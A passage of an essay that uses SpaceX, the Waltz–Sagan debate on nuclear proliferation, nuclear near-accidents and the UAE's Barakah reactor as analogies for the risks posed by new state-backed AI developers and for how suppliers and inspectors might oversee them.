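Titan and the gene-edited babies are well known because of what went wrong, so they can't show how often builders outside the rules cause harm. To calculate a rate, researchers would also have to count the uncertified projects that ended safely. In 2012, for example, the film director James Cameron reached the deepest part of the ocean in the Deepsea Challenger, an experimental vessel that no classification society had certified, and returned unharmed.

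Some newcomers make an established industry more reliable. SpaceX, founded in 2002, failed in its first three attempts to reach orbit with its small Falcon 1 rocket. By the middle of 2025, its larger Falcon 9 had flown about 500 times and had lost its main payload in flight twice, or on 0.4% of flights. A Falcon 9 also destroyed a satellite on the launch pad in 2016. The Atlas V, built by established manufacturers, had never lost a payload in about 100 flights, but that is too few to show that it was safer.

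SpaceX compares more favourably on crewed flights. In 2014 NASA hired SpaceX for $2.6 billion and Boeing for $4.2 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing's first crewed flight, in 2024, had thruster failures and helium leaks, and NASA brought the capsule back empty and returned its two astronauts in a SpaceX capsule.

SpaceX could learn from failures that killed nobody. It lost early rockets with no one aboard, and in 2019 the explosion of a crew capsule during a ground test exposed a flaw in time to fix it. NASA also reviewed the design and could refuse to let its astronauts fly. xAI, now part of the same company, has no customer with that kind of authority over its models.

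## How states new to nuclear technology handled its dangers

Nobody can withhold a licence from a government that wants nuclear weapons, whereas NASA could refuse to let its astronauts fly in an unsafe SpaceX capsule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A nuclear accident, or a war that starts by mistake, could also kill people in countries that had no say in the matter. In both respects, new nuclear states resemble state-backed AI developers more closely than new airlines do.

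### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected new nuclear states to be careful. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued as follows.

1. A nuclear war could destroy a country's main cities, and hardly anything a government could win would be worth that.
2. Leaders don't need to be wise to see this, only sensitive to costs. Even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya became cautious when foreign retaliation threatened their rule.
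3. An attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying every enemy warhead. A weak state can therefore deter a strong one with a few hidden weapons.
4. A small arsenal is easy to hide and control, and its owner has every reason to look after it, since a stray warhead could bring retaliation.

Waltz added that very unstable governments are the least likely to start a nuclear programme, because a programme takes years to produce results. He also pointed out that every nuclear state had kept control of its weapons through a period when they were crude, often while its relations with rivals were at their worst.

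### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, disagreed in a 1994 article, later revised as a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book with Waltz. He accepted that governments want to prevent accidents, but argued that they act through large military organisations, whose members follow fixed routines, look for trouble where they have found it before and pursue their own goals, such as promotion or a bigger budget.

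Sagan built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose processes leave little time to step in. Nuclear forces on high alert have both features. The usual remedies can also backfire. Backup devices make a system harder to understand, and if commanders blame junior staff for accidents, junior staff stop reporting them.

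He gave five reasons why newcomers would face even greater danger than the older nuclear states.

- **Money.** Poorer states build cruder weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed in so much uranium that the weapon would always have been on the verge of going off.
- **Secrecy.** Few outsiders check a hidden programme, and it can't carry out full-scale tests. South African engineers decided that their first device did not meet the safety standards they were drawing up.
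- **Distance.** The United States and the Soviet Union at first had hours to check whether a warning was real. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have very little time.
- **Delegation.** A leader who fears a strike on the capital may let officers fire on their own judgement. Iraq did this in 1991 with chemical and biological weapons, which commanders were to launch at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. During the same war, an exploding ammunition bunker looked so much like a nuclear blast that Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington to ask about it.
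- **Unrest.** In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory. The marshal in charge wanted a dramatic success to protect the programme from radicals.

### Near-accidents in the United States

Much of Sagan's evidence comes from the United States, which he considered a hard test for his theory because its armed forces were professional and under firm civilian control. He described three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

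During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody seems to have considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles to allow a launch without authorisation, and someone altered the evidence before investigators saw it. On October 28, air defence headquarters received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape that simulated an attack.

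The air force also created a danger by adding a safeguard. It kept a B-52 bomber circling over its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could check whether the station had been attacked if communications failed. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and a crash that set them off would have looked like a Soviet attack. One of these bombers did crash near Thule in January 1968. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

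Sagan found that the military learned little from the 1962 incidents and repeated the same kinds of operation during an alert in 1973, so experience gave less protection than one might hope. The incidents arose from a huge arsenal on high alert, which most new nuclear states don't have, so they also weaken the case for treating newcomers as the main danger. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newcomers by keeping few weapons, putting them in civilian custody and storing warheads apart from their missiles.

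He and Waltz therefore agreed more about small arsenals than the titles of their work suggest. They mainly disagreed about whether new nuclear states would keep their arsenals small and off alert.

### What the absence of a disaster shows

Sagan called the newcomers' good record "the lull before the storm". More than two decades later, none of them has had an accidental nuclear explosion, but India came close enough to disaster to give his theory some support. In March 2022 it accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India blamed officers who had not followed procedure and dismissed three of them. Pakistan did not retaliate, which is what Waltz would have expected.

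The newcomers' record is too short to show whether they are more likely than the older nuclear states to have an accidental nuclear explosion. Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa (which gave up its weapons around 1990) have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 145 years, counting India and Pakistan from their 1998 tests. None has had an accidental nuclear explosion, but the true rate could still be as high as 2% a year for each state, at 95% confidence. The five older nuclear states have gone a combined total of about 360 years without one, which only rules out rates above about 0.8%. The newcomers could be as safe as the older states or several times as dangerous.

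Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The cumulative risk of a catastrophic accident grows with time as well as with the number of nuclear states. If each of nine states had an independent 0.1% chance of such an accident each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 36%. With 18 states, the largest number Waltz imagined, it would be 59%.

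### Do new nuclear states fight more?

Conflicts are more common than nuclear accidents, so researchers have used conflicts to study how states behave after getting the bomb. Good Authority published a simple comparison of nine nuclear states, using records of military disputes up to 2001. Six of them (China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain) took part in fewer disputes a year once they had nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union and South Africa took part in more. The United States had the bomb from the start of the period, so there was no earlier rate to compare. Counting only the disputes each state started gave much the same result.

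If nuclear weapons made no difference and each state's dispute rate was as likely to rise as to fall, there would still be a 14% chance of it falling in at least six of the eight states. The Soviet Union's earlier rate is also based on only four years. A statistical model that allowed for economic size and worldwide trends estimated about half a dispute fewer per year for nuclear states, which was close to significant only at the 10% level. Governments tend to want nuclear weapons when they feel threatened, so some of the decline might have happened anyway as the threat passed.

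*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz, 2009) suggests that experience with nuclear weapons matters. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with force or threats, and their opponents were more likely to respond in the same way to challenges from them. The effect reversed as states held the weapons for longer. This fits a compromise between the views of Waltz and Sagan, in which new nuclear states learn caution but the first years are dangerous.

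Other studies compare pairs of states. Earlier research had suggested that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and found no significant difference. Wars between nuclear states (the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan is the usual example) are so rare that one more or fewer can greatly change such an estimate. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, apparently because nuclear states take on wider interests. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states were more likely to fight indirectly.

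Much of the danger may come before a newcomer has any nuclear weapons. Jung found that between 1950 and 2000, states became likely targets of preventive attack, especially by nuclear-armed states, once they started to develop the bomb. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) also describes the path to nuclear weapons as often violent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In the 1950s, senior American officers repeatedly argued for attacking the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew, but Presidents Truman and Eisenhower refused. Even a careful newcomer can therefore raise the risk because of how established powers react.

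### Should established powers share safety technology?

American engineers developed permissive action links, electronic locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters the right code. If a new nuclear state had these locks, a rebellious officer or a thief would find it much harder to use one of its weapons. But a promise to supply the locks would also make it more attractive to build nuclear weapons.

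Suppose two new nuclear states each run a 1% yearly risk of an unauthorised launch, and better locks would halve it. Sharing the locks would cut the combined risk from about 2% to about 1%. If the prospect of help then led two more states to build nuclear weapons, the combined risk would return to about 2%, and the two extra states would also bring other dangers.

Waltz expected the great powers to refuse to help new nuclear states improve their forces, because countries might then build unreliable forces and count on someone else to improve them. Sagan favoured sharing technology that improved only safety and security, but warned that this would be counterproductive if it convinced new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. Developers in Gan's model respond to safer AI in much the same way.

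The United States has shared nuclear safety knowledge selectively. In 1962 it publicly described its approach to weapon safety, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. From the 1970s it secretly helped France with its missiles and warheads, including their safety. China reportedly asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and the United States refused.

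The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million after the September 11, 2001, attacks helping Pakistan secure its weapons. Pakistan received helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training, but not the American locks. American officials worried about the law and about revealing weapon designs, while Pakistani officials feared the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. Sagan had expected new nuclear states to be reluctant to discuss their weaknesses in detail.

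AI developers face a milder version of this dilemma. They already publish much of their safety research, and newcomers have strong commercial reasons to enter even without help. Sharing a method for detecting misuse would therefore probably attract few additional developers. The greater risk is that the method would make models more capable, or that a newcomer would use it to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

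### A first nuclear power station

Governments have been far more willing to help each other with civil nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons, and it advises countries that want their first reactor. In 2007 it published its milestones approach, which divides the work into three phases and covers 19 issues, including safety, waste, funding, staff and the electricity grid.

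1. The country studies what nuclear power would require. At the first milestone, it is ready to make an informed commitment.
2. It passes laws, joins the relevant treaties, sets up an independent regulator and starts training people. At the second milestone, it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract.
3. It builds the plant. At the third milestone, it is ready to commission and operate it.

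The IAEA expects all this to take 10 to 15 years. A country can invite a team of international experts to review its progress, but the agency can't license or forbid a reactor, which is the national regulator's job.

Civil nuclear assistance can also spread weapons. *Spreading Temptation* analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Some may have sought civil help because they already wanted weapons, so the agreements may not have caused all of the difference.

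### Barakah, from policy to power

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry when it decided to build the Barakah plant on its Gulf coast. It bought a South Korean design, hired Korean builders and created a nuclear regulator from scratch.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The government published its nuclear policy and promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel |
| September 2009 | A new law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) |
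| December 2009 | The state nuclear company hired a group led by Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors for about $20 billion |
| July 2012 | FANR licensed construction of the first two reactors, and work began |
| February 2020 | FANR licensed the first reactor to operate |
| August 2020 | The first reactor started up and joined the grid |
| September 2024 | The fourth reactor entered commercial operation |

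The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, was three months old when the government signed the reactor contract, but it had nearly three years before it had to decide whether to allow construction. It filled its early posts with experienced foreigners, including its first director general, William Travers, who had been the top staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It could also draw on the Korean regulator's review of two reactors of the same design. IAEA teams reviewed the country's preparations in 2011 and 2018.

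A country that imports a reactor design gets the supplier's mistakes as well as its experience. In 2013, Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts. Replacing cables delayed the Korean reactor that served as the model for the UAE's Barakah plant. In 2018, Barakah's owner confirmed voids in the concrete of at least two of the plant's containment buildings.

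The United Arab Emirates' first reactor was due to start in 2017 but started three years late, partly because its operators needed more training. The government accepted this expensive delay, although the nuclear regulator, FANR, and the reactor's owner both belonged to the state.

A few years of operation can't show whether Barakah is as safe as older plants. By the end of 2026, its four reactors will have run for about 18 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have had three famous accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Even if Barakah were ten times as dangerous as that average, it would have about a 97% chance of running for 18 reactor-years without such an accident. All three accidents happened in countries with long nuclear experience, although those countries also had many of the world's reactors.

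### How well the comparison fits state-backed AI

Waltz's optimism depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, and thought a rapid spread could be destabilising because governments need time to learn. AI spreads much faster, because new developers catch up quickly and anyone can copy a published model in hours. If new AI developers also have a dangerous early period, several could go through it at once.

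Fear of retaliation would also give AI developers less reason to be careful than it gives nuclear states. A government that launches a missile can expect retaliation against its own cities. If criminals misuse a state-backed developer's open-weight model, victims may not know which model was used, and a foreign government would be unlikely to bomb the developer's country over it. A private company has no cities that could be attacked in return, though its own government can regulate it.

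Sagan's arguments apply better to AI. A secret AI project would have fewer outsiders to notice mistakes, and its staff might hide incidents to protect their careers. However, AI developers can learn from the small faults that millions of people expose by using a popular chatbot, whereas an army can't gain experience by fighting nuclear wars.

Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show which model is training inside or how well anyone has tested it. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and seal containers, while AI inspectors would need access to the computers, records and staff.

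Barakah is the more useful model for a state-backed AI project that depends on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing partly to get American cooperation, and those terms are binding, unlike the AI accords between governments and companies. Advanced chips could give suppliers similar influence, since few companies can make them. The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales to Gulf developers, and it could also require outside testing of the models they train. But a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while chips keep working for years after delivery, and a finished model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. The supplier would therefore have to secure agreement on safety conditions before shipping the chips, and it would lose its influence if the buyer could get equally good ones elsewhere.
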